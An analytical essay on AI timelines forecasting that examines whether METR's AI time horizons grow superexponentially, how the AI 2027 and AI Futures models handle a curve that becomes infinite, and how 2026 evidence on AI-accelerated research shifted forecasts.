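They took more care with the later median of 0.92, which drew on Lifland's blind ratings of how hard different doublings would be. The ratings rest on the argument that planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes help with almost every long project, and at many points within each one. A small improvement in these skills could therefore extend the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000. Getting from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks depends more on specialized knowledge, which an AI has to acquire piece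 by piece.

Based on experience with coding projects, Lifland expected doublings to get substantially easier somewhere between weeks and months. A four-month project seemed to need much more planning and error correction than a one-month project, while a four-hour project seemed to differ less from a one-hour project. By these ratings, a constant d is too aggressive at short horizons, but Lifland kept it for simplicity.

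Rating the doublings blind made it harder to choose a date first and find a d to match. The ratings are still one person's sense of which projects people find hard, applied to AIs that have never done them. titotal has the opposite intuition, that an amateur can do a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. There are also far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks, and titotal expects this to matter even more for language models, which learn from huge amounts of text.

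The ratings also did not test whether horizons become infinite at all. The first property the AI Futures Project listed for its growth function was a singularity at a finite level of effective compute, so the ratings could affect only the level at which it occurs.

Filan suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the past data and put the asymptote in 2045. Lifland said this problem is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more of them agree on. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, making each doubling 1.9% shorter than the last, instead of 10%, moves the date of infinity from December 2028 to March 2045. The second doubling would take only 11 days longer than it would in the 10% case.

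### Different curves through the same points

In principle, past data could settle whether, or when, horizons will become infinite. Lifland gave the data some weight but felt that tuning d to them was slightly like cheating, because the belief that horizons would eventually become infinite didn't come from the data.

titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the AI 2027 formula. Its best fit has a horizon of 9.5 minutes at the start of the simulation in 2025, a first doubling time of 0.3855 years (4.6 months) and doublings that shrink by 8.38% each time. Dividing the first doubling time by the shrinkage gives an infinite horizon after 4.6 years, before 2030. The other curve, which titotal named "quadexp", starts from the same 9.5 minutes and is also superexponential, but predicts a horizon of only a few months in 2030. titotal found a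 negligible difference in how well they fit.

An error in AI 2027's own graph illustrates the same point. The graph on its website was meant to show each doubling taking 15% less time than the last, which would make the horizon infinite at a finite date. According to the AI Futures Project's later correction, the code instead made the logarithm of the horizon grow in line with e^(0.395 × t^1.15). That expression is finite at every date, so the curve in the best-known picture of AI 2027's superexponential growth never becomes infinite. Readers compared new models with it for months, and nobody could have noticed this from the part of the curve shown.

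Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, ran a more systematic comparison in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight kinds of curve to the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons and to three other measures of capability. One was a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t0 − t), which becomes infinite at t0. The logarithm of the horizon follows exactly this curve if β falls steadily to zero, as in the four-year example. Near the date they become infinite, horizons on this curve grow even faster than under the AI 2027 formula, which wasn't among the eight.

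Epoch AI fitted each curve to the AI models released up to some date and scored its predictions for the next six months, so that a curve couldn't score well just by fitting old points. It then added another data point and repeated the test. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, including METR's. Across those three, a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for earlier models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

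A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, so the description that performed best never reaches infinity at a finite date. But several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, and Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate. Six months is also a short test, since curves with completely different forecasts for 2030 can have almost the same forecast for the next six months.

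Published doubling times show how much the fitted date for infinite horizons can change. On the AI 2027 curve, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time left before the horizon becomes infinite. The doubling time plotted against the date is therefore a straight line that reaches zero when the horizon becomes infinite, and two doubling times are enough to draw it.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. The midpoints of those periods are ten months apart, so the doubling time fell by five days a month, and a straight line through the two figures reaches zero in July 2027. But Kwa and colleagues had estimated 143 days for the models of 2024, and if that replaces Greenblatt's figure for 2024, the line reaches zero in 2039. If the recently reported doubling time of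 3.6 months applies to the middle of 2026, a line from Greenblatt's figure for 2025 through that point reaches zero in 2031.

These are rough calculations from estimates made with different models and task suites, but a more elaborate fit would have the same problem, because the date depends on the change in the doubling time, which is the difference between two noisy numbers. The AI Futures Project itself said in late 2025 that the data were not strong evidence for or against superexponential growth.

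### Why one speed-up looks like many

If the doubling time drops once, from seven months to 3.7, and then stays there, the next five doublings take about 18.4 months and multiply the horizon by 32. Five doublings on the AI 2027 curve take about the same time in total, at 4.5, 4.05, 3.65, 3.28 and 2.95 months. During that period, the horizons on the two curves never differ by much more than a quarter. This is far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, whose confidence interval spanned a factor of twelve. The curves separate only later, when the AI 2027 curve completes another five doublings in 11 months and the exponential takes 18.4 again.

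There are good reasons to expect a single step up in the growth rate. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reads METR's chart as a fast trend followed by a faster one that began in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster pace to developers rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once that spending is a sizable share of total spending, it can't keep growing faster than the total, so the essay expected growth in time horizons to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

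Shrinking delays between training and release can also make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. The AI 2027 forecasters cited reports that GPT-4 came out seven months after its initial training ended and Grok 3 after one month, and took the shrinking delay as a reason to expect superexponential growth. titotal pointed out that it suggests the opposite. If delays fall by six months over two years of releases, two and a half years of progress appear to happen in two, and the doubling time looks a fifth shorter than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The effect is also temporary, since delays can't fall below zero.

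Some of the speed-up in 2024 may also come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's scale between 2 and 30 minutes. The leading models were passing through that range at the time. The flat stretch can't explain the fast growth after models left it.

Growth can speed up year after year and still settle into an exponential. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of leading AI companies' combined revenue. Excluding Google's Gemini, it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. The corresponding doubling times are 7.2, 5.4 and 4.0 months. Each is about 25% shorter than the last, a pattern that leads to infinity if extended forward.

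Todd's more ordinary explanation is that total revenue growth sped up because Anthropic's share of revenue rose. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Once Anthropic makes up nearly all of the total, the doubling time can't fall below Anthropic's own 3.6 months unless Anthropic's growth also speeds up. AI capabilities could behave in the same way if a new training method gradually replaces an older, slower one.

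### The record since the 2025 forecasts

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). A reader replied that this looked like strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential model, since its graph showed four hours by the end of the year. The objection to the graph was fair, but the graph was more aggressive than the forecasting model behind it. The table compares measured 80% horizons with the AI 2027 formula (d = 0.9) and with an exponential that has the same 4.5-month first doubling. Neither curve includes any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

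| Date | Formula, d = 0.9 | Exponential | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 34 minutes | 33 minutes | 25 minutes (GPT-5) |
| February 2026 | 99 minutes | 84 minutes | 70 minutes (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 12 hours | 5.4 hours | perhaps 4 to 10 hours |

GPT-5 fell short of both curves, which were only a minute apart, so its result couldn't favor one over the other. The last entry is an estimate based on the report that recent models can do tasks of about a working week. Earlier models' 50% horizons were 4 to 10 times their 80% horizons, so if a working week is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is 4 to 10 hours. That is closer to the exponential, but the estimate is so rough that it is weak evidence against the formula. After 20 months, the two predictions still differ by little more than a factor of two.

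AI time horizons are much shorter on companies' own work than on benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At 80% success, the horizon in the AI 2027 scenario was 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. METR-style horizons, estimated from a general capability index, were 33 and 41 times the internal figures. The scenario's horizon was therefore about three times too long for benchmark tasks, or less than two doublings ahead, but about a hundred times too long for ordinary research work.

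A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would not change the date when horizons become infinite, because it multiplies every horizon by the same factor. But Naam reports that the gap is widening, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or the METR-style estimates predicted. If that continues, horizons on real work could keep growing at a moderate pace even as benchmark horizons approach infinity.

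### Have success curves flattened?

Lifland's theory also predicts that success curves will get flatter. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said this was perhaps not happening yet, but METR's published horizons suggest that it was. The 50% and 80% horizons determine a logistic curve's slope, β, and the success rate at any other task length.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | β | Implied success on one-minute tasks |
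|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.01 | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.81 | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 0.60 | 98.0% |

β fell by about 0.2 every half-year, while success on very short tasks barely changed. This is the pattern in the four-year example, and extending it would bring β to zero around the middle of 2027.

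That date is very sensitive to the estimated 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, though. If that horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, and the 80% horizon was right, β reaches zero in 2035. If it was 66 hours, the top of the interval, β should have reached zero in August 2026.

The flattening could also come from faulty short tasks, which even the best agents fail. As agents pass more of the long tasks but keep failing these short ones, the fitted curve has to become shallower. METR also measured Opus 4.6 on a newer suite than it used for the other two models. Someone would need to remove the faulty tasks and compare all the models on one suite to find out whether the agents themselves are changing.

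### METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed

In November 2026 METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR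 guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the investigators didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

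A doubling in speed sounds like the start of an explosion, but it is a comparison between two periods, and a single step would produce the same result. Suppose the number of horizon doublings per month rises in proportion to the speed of progress on the index. If the speed-up was one step, the horizon never becomes infinite. If growth instead follows the AI 2027 formula throughout, each possible size of the speed-up implies a date:

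| Speed since October 2025, relative to before | Infinite horizon, if doublings keep shortening |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest alternative analysis) | 2039 |
| 1.4 times (models from all developers) | mid-2029 |
| 2 times (METR's rounded estimate) | August 2027 |
| 3 times (METR would not be surprised) | January 2027 |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a reason to doubt that the pace will stay at the new level. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at double speed. Cotra estimates that researchers may already need to be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Progress will keep speeding up if AI's contribution grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and otherwise it will slow down again.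 METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

This supports the part of the forecast in which AI speeds up AI research. It provides little evidence about d, which describes how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon requires. The AI Futures Project expects scores on the Epoch index to rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute and eventually level off, without becoming infinite. Whether progress is ahead of AI 2027 can therefore depend on the measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario, while Naam's comparison puts horizons behind it.

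### Measurements that could separate the curves

It would be most useful to measure how horizons grow with effective compute instead of with time. If AI speeds up research, horizons will grow faster over time even when every doubling needs the same increase in effective compute. Suppose one doubling takes a threefold increase. If later doublings also take a threefold increase but arrive sooner, the cause is faster research, and d is 1. If the next two take only a 2.5-fold and then a 2.1-fold increase, d is below 1. Outsiders can't easily make this comparison, because it requires developers' records of training compute and efficiency gains.

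To tell superexponential from exponential growth by dates alone, forecasters would need a long run of doublings on one task suite. Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and its next doubling takes 3.6 months. If each doubling then takes 92% as long as the one before (d = 0.92), the horizon reaches 32 working weeks in early 2028 and becomes infinite in August 2030. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon in early 2028 is about 19 weeks. METR would have to distinguish two horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.7. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spanned a much larger factor.

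That would require many tasks that take people more than half a year. At the hourly pay Kwa and colleagues assumed, one human attempt at a 32-week task would cost about $184,000.

If the doubling time were still 3.6 months after several more years, that would be strong evidence against a d of 0.92, though not against superexponential growth that starts later. A steadily falling doubling time would rule out a plain exponential, but it wouldn't show that the horizon will ever become infinite, because doubling times can fall too slowly for that.

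## How do forecasting models handle the infinity?

A model can contain a curve that becomes infinite and still give ordinary dates, as long as the forecaster uses the curve only to find when the horizon passes some finite level. Every version of the AI Futures Project's model has worked this way. The infinity still affects the results, because in some simulations it sets a latest possible date for passing that level.

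### Stopping at a required horizon

In the time-horizon method of April 2025, each run of the simulation randomly draws the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. It then counts the doublings from 15 minutes to that horizon, adds up the time they take and stops. The required horizon is always finite, so no run reaches the infinity. Lifland and Jurkovic then add a median of four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and allow about a month for companies having better models than they have released.

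The draws center on ten work-years for Lifland and 1.5 work-months for Jurkovic, whose 80% range runs from 16 hours to two work-years. The type of growth is also random. Lifland gave exponential growth a 45% probability, superexponential 45% and subexponential 10%, while Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively.

With a mixture like this, the median can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose every other input stays at Lifland's central value and AI gives no help with research. Then the 45% of runs with superexponential growth reach ten work-years after 37 months, another 45% after 73 months and the remaining 10% after 168 months. The median is 73 months, but it would have been 37 months if Lifland had given superexponential growth a weight of 51%. In the actual simulation the other inputs vary too, so the median changes gradually between those values as the weights change.

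A superexponential run that stops early still reaches the required horizon before its blow-up date. In about nine out of ten superexponential runs, that date falls within 90 months of the start. So at least 40% of Lifland's runs reach the required horizon by September 2032, however long that horizon is.

### A lower target, with the other difficulties added separately

Lifland and Jurkovic's other method, "benchmarks and gaps", uses much less of the curve. It first forecasts when AI will score about as well as the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. They fitted a logistic curve with a ceiling to past scores, so the score can't become infinite. After that, the horizon has to reach only about one work-month at 80% reliability, on tasks that come with clear instructions and tests.

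The remaining differences between such tasks and a superhuman coder's job have their own estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. These are Lifland's medians:

| What the AI still has to learn | Months |
|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 |
| Working without tests or other supplied feedback | 6 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 |
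| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 |
| Being fast and cheap enough | 6.9 |
| Anything the forecasters had missed | 5.5 |

The horizon accounts for less than half of the total. Starting from 15 minutes, the superexponential and exponential curves reach a target of one work-month 14 months apart and a target of ten work-years 36 months apart, so the choice of curve matters less for the shorter target.

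However, most of the other entries are guesses, and Lifland and Jurkovic say they estimated them much less rigorously than the horizon. Jurkovic's median for working without supplied feedback was 3 months, while forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 18 months. Lifland's median from this method was 2028, a year later than from the horizon method.

### Letting the acceleration begin later

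The May 2025 update kept the required horizon but made superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons, so the acceleration can begin later. A later start delays the infinity by more than it delays a finite target. Suppose doublings take 4.5 months until the horizon reaches some length, and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before:

| Horizon at which doublings start to shrink | Ten work-years | Infinite |
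|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 months | 45 months |
| One working day | 54 months | 67 months |
| One work-month | 65 months | 87 months |
| One work-year | 72 months | 103 months |
| Never | 73 months | never |

If the shrinking begins at one work-year, the horizon reaches ten work-years only about two months sooner than on the exponential curve. The horizon still becomes infinite at a finite date, but this has almost no effect on the forecast.

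The May update moved Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder back 18 months, from August 2027 to February 2029. Only about six of those months came from the later start and the new uncertainty about d, so roughly two-thirds of the shift must have come from changes unrelated to the shape of the curve. The 80% range also widened, from 2025–2039 to 2026–2052.

### Infinity at a fixed amount of effective compute

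The December 2025 model measures doublings in effective compute instead of time. Reaching an infinite horizon takes 1/(1 − d) times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the first doubling, which is 12.5 times as many at Lifland's preferred d of 0.92. If the first doubling takes 0.4 orders of magnitude, or about 2.5-fold growth, an infinite horizon takes 5 orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold growth.

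The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends on how fast effective compute grows. If compute grows tenfold every year, the horizon becomes infinite after five years. If growth slows after two years to tenfold every two years, the remaining three tenfold increases take six more years, for a total of eight.

If growth in effective compute keeps slowing, the horizon may never become infinite. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold in the first year, and the number of tenfold increases then falls by a quarter each year. Growth is 5.6-fold in the second year and 3.7-fold in the third. The total over all years is only four tenfold increases. If the curve reaches infinity at five, a horizon that starts at 15 minutes would level off at about 81 work-years.

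The forecasters do expect growth in computing power to slow. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, uses a projection chosen partly to resemble theirs. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, and the rate declines to 1.25-fold by 2058. Software improvements add to this growth. In any run that hasn't produced an automated coder by 2030, computing power therefore grows by a smaller percentage each year, which pushes the late dates further out.

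In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one of the model's developers explained that the model uses the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The developers convert the recent trend of horizons by release date into a trend by effective compute, then extend it to the horizon an automated coder needs. A separate curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute, and it reaches 100% at the level where the extended trend meets that horizon.

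Kokotajlo suggested that people who expect horizons to grow exponentially, but also expect some AI to eventually beat humans at tasks of every length, could instead model the infinity as a sudden jump on an unknown date. For example, if the jump has a 10% chance of happening each year, about half of the simulated futures will have had it within seven years. The horizon jumps abruptly in each simulated future, but the overall probability of having reached an infinite horizon rises smoothly.

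### How much still depends on d

Measuring progress in effective compute doesn't make d less important. The table shows how much effective compute different requirements take, starting from a time horizon of 15 minutes. The unit is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute that the first doubling takes, so 8.8 means 8.8 times that number.

| Required horizon | d = 0.85 | d = 0.92 | d = 1 |
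|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 5.2 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Three work-years | 6.0 | 8.8 | 14.6 |
| 125 work-years | 6.4 | 10.1 | 19.9 |
| Infinite | 6.7 | 12.5 | never |

At d = 0.92, raising the requirement from three work-years to 125 adds only 15% to the number of tenfold increases needed. Raising d from 0.92 to 1, with the requirement still at three work-years, adds 66%. If most runs have a d well below 1, the median depends strongly on d and barely on the requirement.

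Kwa found that changing d alone in the published model could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. One of the model's developers raised d to 0.99 and got January 2040. Keeping the original d and raising the present doubling time to 9.5 months gave almost the same date, December 2039. One user set d to 1, which makes the horizon grow exponentially with effective compute, and got 2042.

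The change was smaller with Kokotajlo's inputs. With a pure exponential, the automated coder arrived in 2034, five years later than with the superexponential trend, according to the AI Futures Project. When Kokotajlo also shortened the present doubling time to about four months, the pace of recent models, the date moved up to 2030. Kokotajlo required a much shorter horizon than Lifland's 125 years, which leaves fewer doublings for d to affect.

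Changing d alone may be a misleading test, though. A commenter on the December model pointed out that the argument for an infinite horizon is about how horizons respond to effective compute, and doesn't show that less effective compute is enough to automate coding. If the curve bends upwards, it crosses any required horizon sooner, but the AI at that point is no more capable than it would have been if horizons had grown more slowly.

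Suppose that automating coding takes four tenfold increases in effective compute, and that the first doubling of the horizon takes 0.4 of a tenfold increase. The AI that can automate coding then has a horizon of 81 work-years if d = 0.92, but if d = 1 it has had ten doublings and its horizon is 256 hours, or about a month and a half of work. A forecaster who believes in exponential growth should therefore require a much shorter horizon for automating coding than one who believes in superexponential growth.

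One of the developers replied that they link a very long horizon to replacing coders because the horizon is direct evidence that an AI can do so. That link is reasonable if the forecaster has good grounds for the required horizon, but those grounds are weak. Kokotajlo also acknowledged that switching to an exponential changes how to interpret a horizon, so the required horizon might have to change too. The range from 2028 to 2049 fairly measures the model's sensitivity, but it probably exaggerates how much a forecaster with consistent beliefs would move the date.

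### After the automated coder

In the December model, horizons keep growing after the automated coder arrives but no longer affect the results. The model then tracks how quickly AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The next milestone is an AI whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. Later milestones are for AI that outperforms experts in general.

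A different infinity can appear at this stage if AI is doing all the research and its speed-up of that research keeps doubling. If each doubling takes b times as long as the last, and b is a constant below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as before. In the takeoff forecast published with AI 2027, b was about 0.7. With b at 0.7 and a first doubling of six months, research would become infinitely fast after 20 months.

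In the December model's median case, research taste alone makes each doubling take 1.2 times as long as the last (b = 1.2), so growth does not reach infinity at a finite date. The ratio b is below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. These figures leave out growth in computing power and further gains in coding, both of which speed up progress.

The model caps AI abilities at assumed limits of intelligence, so abilities level off near those limits instead of becoming infinite. The AI Futures Project reports that these limits usually have little effect on when superintelligence arrives.

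Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also caps software progress. They estimate that once AI has automated AI research, software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its effective limits. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, about tenfold a year, gains of that size would take 6 to 16 years. They think there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

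Their central estimate for the returns to research corresponds to a b of about 0.89 under the AI Futures Project's conversion. If b stayed at that value, software would reach the lower limit after 90% of the time to the infinity had passed, and the higher limit after 99.8%. The limits determine how good the software gets, but they have little effect on the timing of the explosion.

The developers also had to prevent an infinity in the formula that combines researchers' work with computing power for experiments. A common choice in economics is to multiply the two together, each raised to some power. With that formula, a fixed number of researchers could make infinitely fast progress if they had infinite computing power. Lifland thought this implausible and chose a formula in which each input limits the other:

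X = (aC^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here X is the rate of experiments, C is computing power and L is labor, after adjustments for diminishing returns. The weight a lies between 0 and 1. In the median case ρ is about −0.155. Because ρ is negative, C^ρ shrinks toward zero as C grows, and X approaches a finite limit. With equal weights, even infinite computing power would multiply X by only about 88.

Kwa disagreed that infinite progress would be absurd with infinite computing power, because developers could then find algorithms that would otherwise take billions of years to find. But Kwa noted that the choice between the two formulas makes little difference to the forecast, since the ratio of labor to computing power changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the relevant period. The formulas differ greatly only when one input is vastly larger than the other.

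### Acceleration from the curve and acceleration from AI research

Horizon doublings can speed up because each one needs less effective compute than the last, or because AI makes effective compute grow faster. Suppose the first doubling takes 0.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. That doubling takes 4.8 months. If each doubling needs 0.92 times as much effective compute as the one before (d = 0.92), the requirement halves after a little over eight doublings. If AI has also doubled the growth rate of effective compute by then, the next doubling takes 1.2 months, a quarter of the original time. On a logarithmic scale, half of that acceleration comes from the assumed curve and would happen even if AI never contributed to research.

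In the AI 2027 model, AI's help with research removed much of the difference between the superexponential and exponential forecasts. Without that help, the two curves reach a time horizon of ten work-years 36 months apart. With it, and with central inputs, the superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 on the superexponential trend and in September 2028 on the exponential one, 20 months apart. The gap shrinks because faster research shortens both waits but takes more months off the longer one.

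Lifland and Jurkovic meant the speed-up from AI to rise gradually from its 2025 level to the level of a superhuman coder, but an error in the code made it too large in between. If those levels were 1.1 and 8.5, for example, the speed-up halfway was 3.06 instead of 1.87. They later estimated that the error had moved the median forecast by about nine months.

The December model put the same milestone in December 2031, almost five years later than the AI 2027 model, though both used a superexponential trend. The AI Futures Project breaks the difference down roughly as follows:

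| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly for the growth of horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting computing power for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |

AI's contribution shrank partly because the error was corrected and partly because the newer model accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The older model had assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. Only the change in the first row mainly concerns the horizon curve, and none of the changes stopped the curve from reaching infinity at a finite date.

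### A model without horizons

In a research note published in February 2026, Kwa tests what happens without a superexponential trend. The note's model doesn't use time horizons and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its main variable is f, the fraction of AI research that AI can do. People have to do the rest, so research labor is effectively multiplied by 1/(1 − f). Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a multiplier between 1.33 and 2.

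The multiplier in this formula, 1/(1 − f), also becomes infinite when f reaches 100%. Kwa therefore made f follow a logistic curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. The multiplier is 100 when f is 99% and 1,000 when f is 99.9%, but it is finite at every level of effective compute.

The AI Futures Project made the opposite choice for coding. Its automation curve levels off above 100%, by default at 105%, so it passes 100% at a finite amount of effective compute. A curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would imply that people would always be better at some coding tasks, which the forecasters consider unrealistic. Their model avoids an infinite speed-up because even a fully automated task uses some computing power, and experiments also limit the pace of research.

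Kwa's median date for automating 99% of AI research was 2032. In most simulations, AI software became at least a thousand times as efficient by 2035. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

A forecast of the early 2030s doesn't need an infinite horizon. Kwa's result is weaker as independent evidence for that date because its inputs, according to METR, are educated guesses taken from other timelines models and from asking around. The simpler model is also of limited use for predicting what happens after AI has taken over nearly all the research, because it doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill.

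### The 2026 updates

The forecast still depended on time horizons in the spring. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after he shortened his estimate of the present doubling time and cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. With d = 0.92 and a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement would bring the date forward by only two or three months, so the faster doubling time probably mattered much more.

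By August, the forecasters had lost confidence in horizons as the main input. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed two "huge weaknesses" of the method. The first was that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would correspond to one. The second was that people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which could lead to vastly different predictions.

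Two other methods estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which gets the most weight, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so this method extrapolates the uplift minus 1.

In the simplest version, with Kokotajlo's August estimates, the uplift was 2, its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or a little over 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

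Uplift has an advantage over horizons as a target because it is finite and the forecasters roughly agree on the value required. The full model puts the required uplift at 32 instead of 20, a difference of three and a half months at this pace. By comparison, horizons of one year and 125 years are seven doublings apart, or 28 months if every doubling takes four months.

However, uplift is harder to measure. Anthropic's staff surveys implied that it rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part.

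In the uplift method, uplift still grows faster than exponentially as the automated coder gets close, because the automation curve passes 100%. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this matters much less than the superexponential trend did for horizons, since uplift growth is close to exponential before that point.

All three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their overall forecasts for the automated coder, assuming that nobody slows AI down, still differed by more than two years:

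| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The August version also changed how the model treats self-improvement. Developers now have to train an AI model before they benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In a quarter of the simulations, Halstead also set by hand a six-month minimum for getting from the automated coder to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. These changes slow the feedback from AI research, the part of the forecast where Ord's argument about generation times applies.

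The forecast changed again in November, this time with almost no influence from time horizons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues started from METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was making progress and calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. They now think an AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody substantially slows development.

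None of the simple models listed for that date extrapolates time horizons. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how it handles uncertainty in the inputs. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

They also ran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median in those runs was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because this implied slower growth than in most runs that reached 1.7.

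That filtering leaves a small and unusual set of runs. Even with Kokotajlo's August inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If the model was wrong about how fast AI would start to help, the surviving runs may also be wrong about what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

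Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often think that collecting data in other fields will hold AI up, and the findings don't address that. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. If so, AI's own contribution is smaller than 1.7-fold, and the filter has kept runs in which AI research takes off too early.

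## What does an infinite value in a model say about the real world?

Forecasters disagree about what the date when a curve becomes infinite means. It could be an artefact that discredits the curve, a deadline by which the curve has to fail, the moment when AI matches people on tasks of every length, or the start of unlimited growth in intelligence. Each interpretation leads us to expect different observations.

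| Meaning of the blow-up date | Who holds it | What we would observe |
|---|---|---|
| An artefact that discredits the curve | titotal comes closest | From the start, the curve predicts new results no better than simpler curves do |
| A deadline before which the curve must fail | Ord | Doubling times shrink for a while, then stop shrinking |
| AI matches people on tasks of every length | AI Futures Project | Success rates stop falling as tasks get longer, while other measures of AI stay finite |
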